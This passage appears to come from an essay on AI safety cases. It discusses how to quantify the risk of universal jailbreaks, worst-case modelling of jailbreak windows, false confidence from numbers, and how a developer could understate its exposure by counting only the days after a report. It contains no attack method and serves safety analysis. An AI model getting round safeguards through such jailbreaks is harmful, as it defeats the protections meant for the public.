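The risk from unknown attacks can be partly quantified, because a developer can measure how long skilled people take to find a jailbreak, and how long its staff take to notice and repair one, without knowing how the next one will work. In its 2025 report, Anthropic estimates how often universal jailbreaks will be available, although it says that no solid statistics exist from which to calculate the risk of a catastrophe.

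When measurement fails, a developer can sometimes assume the worst. The simulation by Clymer and colleagues assumes that a universal jailbreak will appear, so it doesn't need a probability for that event, and calculates how much time the developer has to respond. The objection still holds for a capable group that has a secret jailbreak and is in no hurry. A safety case should state that it does not cover such a group rather than assign the risk a small probability.

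A second objection is that people will trust a number more than they should. Safety researchers use the term "probative blindness" for work that raises confidence in a system without revealing much about its safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a reassessment of safety cases for advanced AI, cites a paper on this problem. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn against making every assumption pessimistic to compensate, because a safety case that keeps "crying wolf" burdens developers for no reason.

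A safety case that leaves out the numbers can still create false confidence. "Significant obstacles" can reassure a reader as much as "1 day out of 5–10", but only the second can turn out to be wrong. If publicly known universal jailbreaks were available on 120 days in a year, Anthropic's expectation would have failed. The more practical danger is that the developer chooses what to count. If attackers find an average of four jailbreaks a year at random times, use each for 50 days before anyone reports it, and lose it 10 days later, the developer is exposed 48% of the time. It can publish a figure of 10% by counting only the days after each report.
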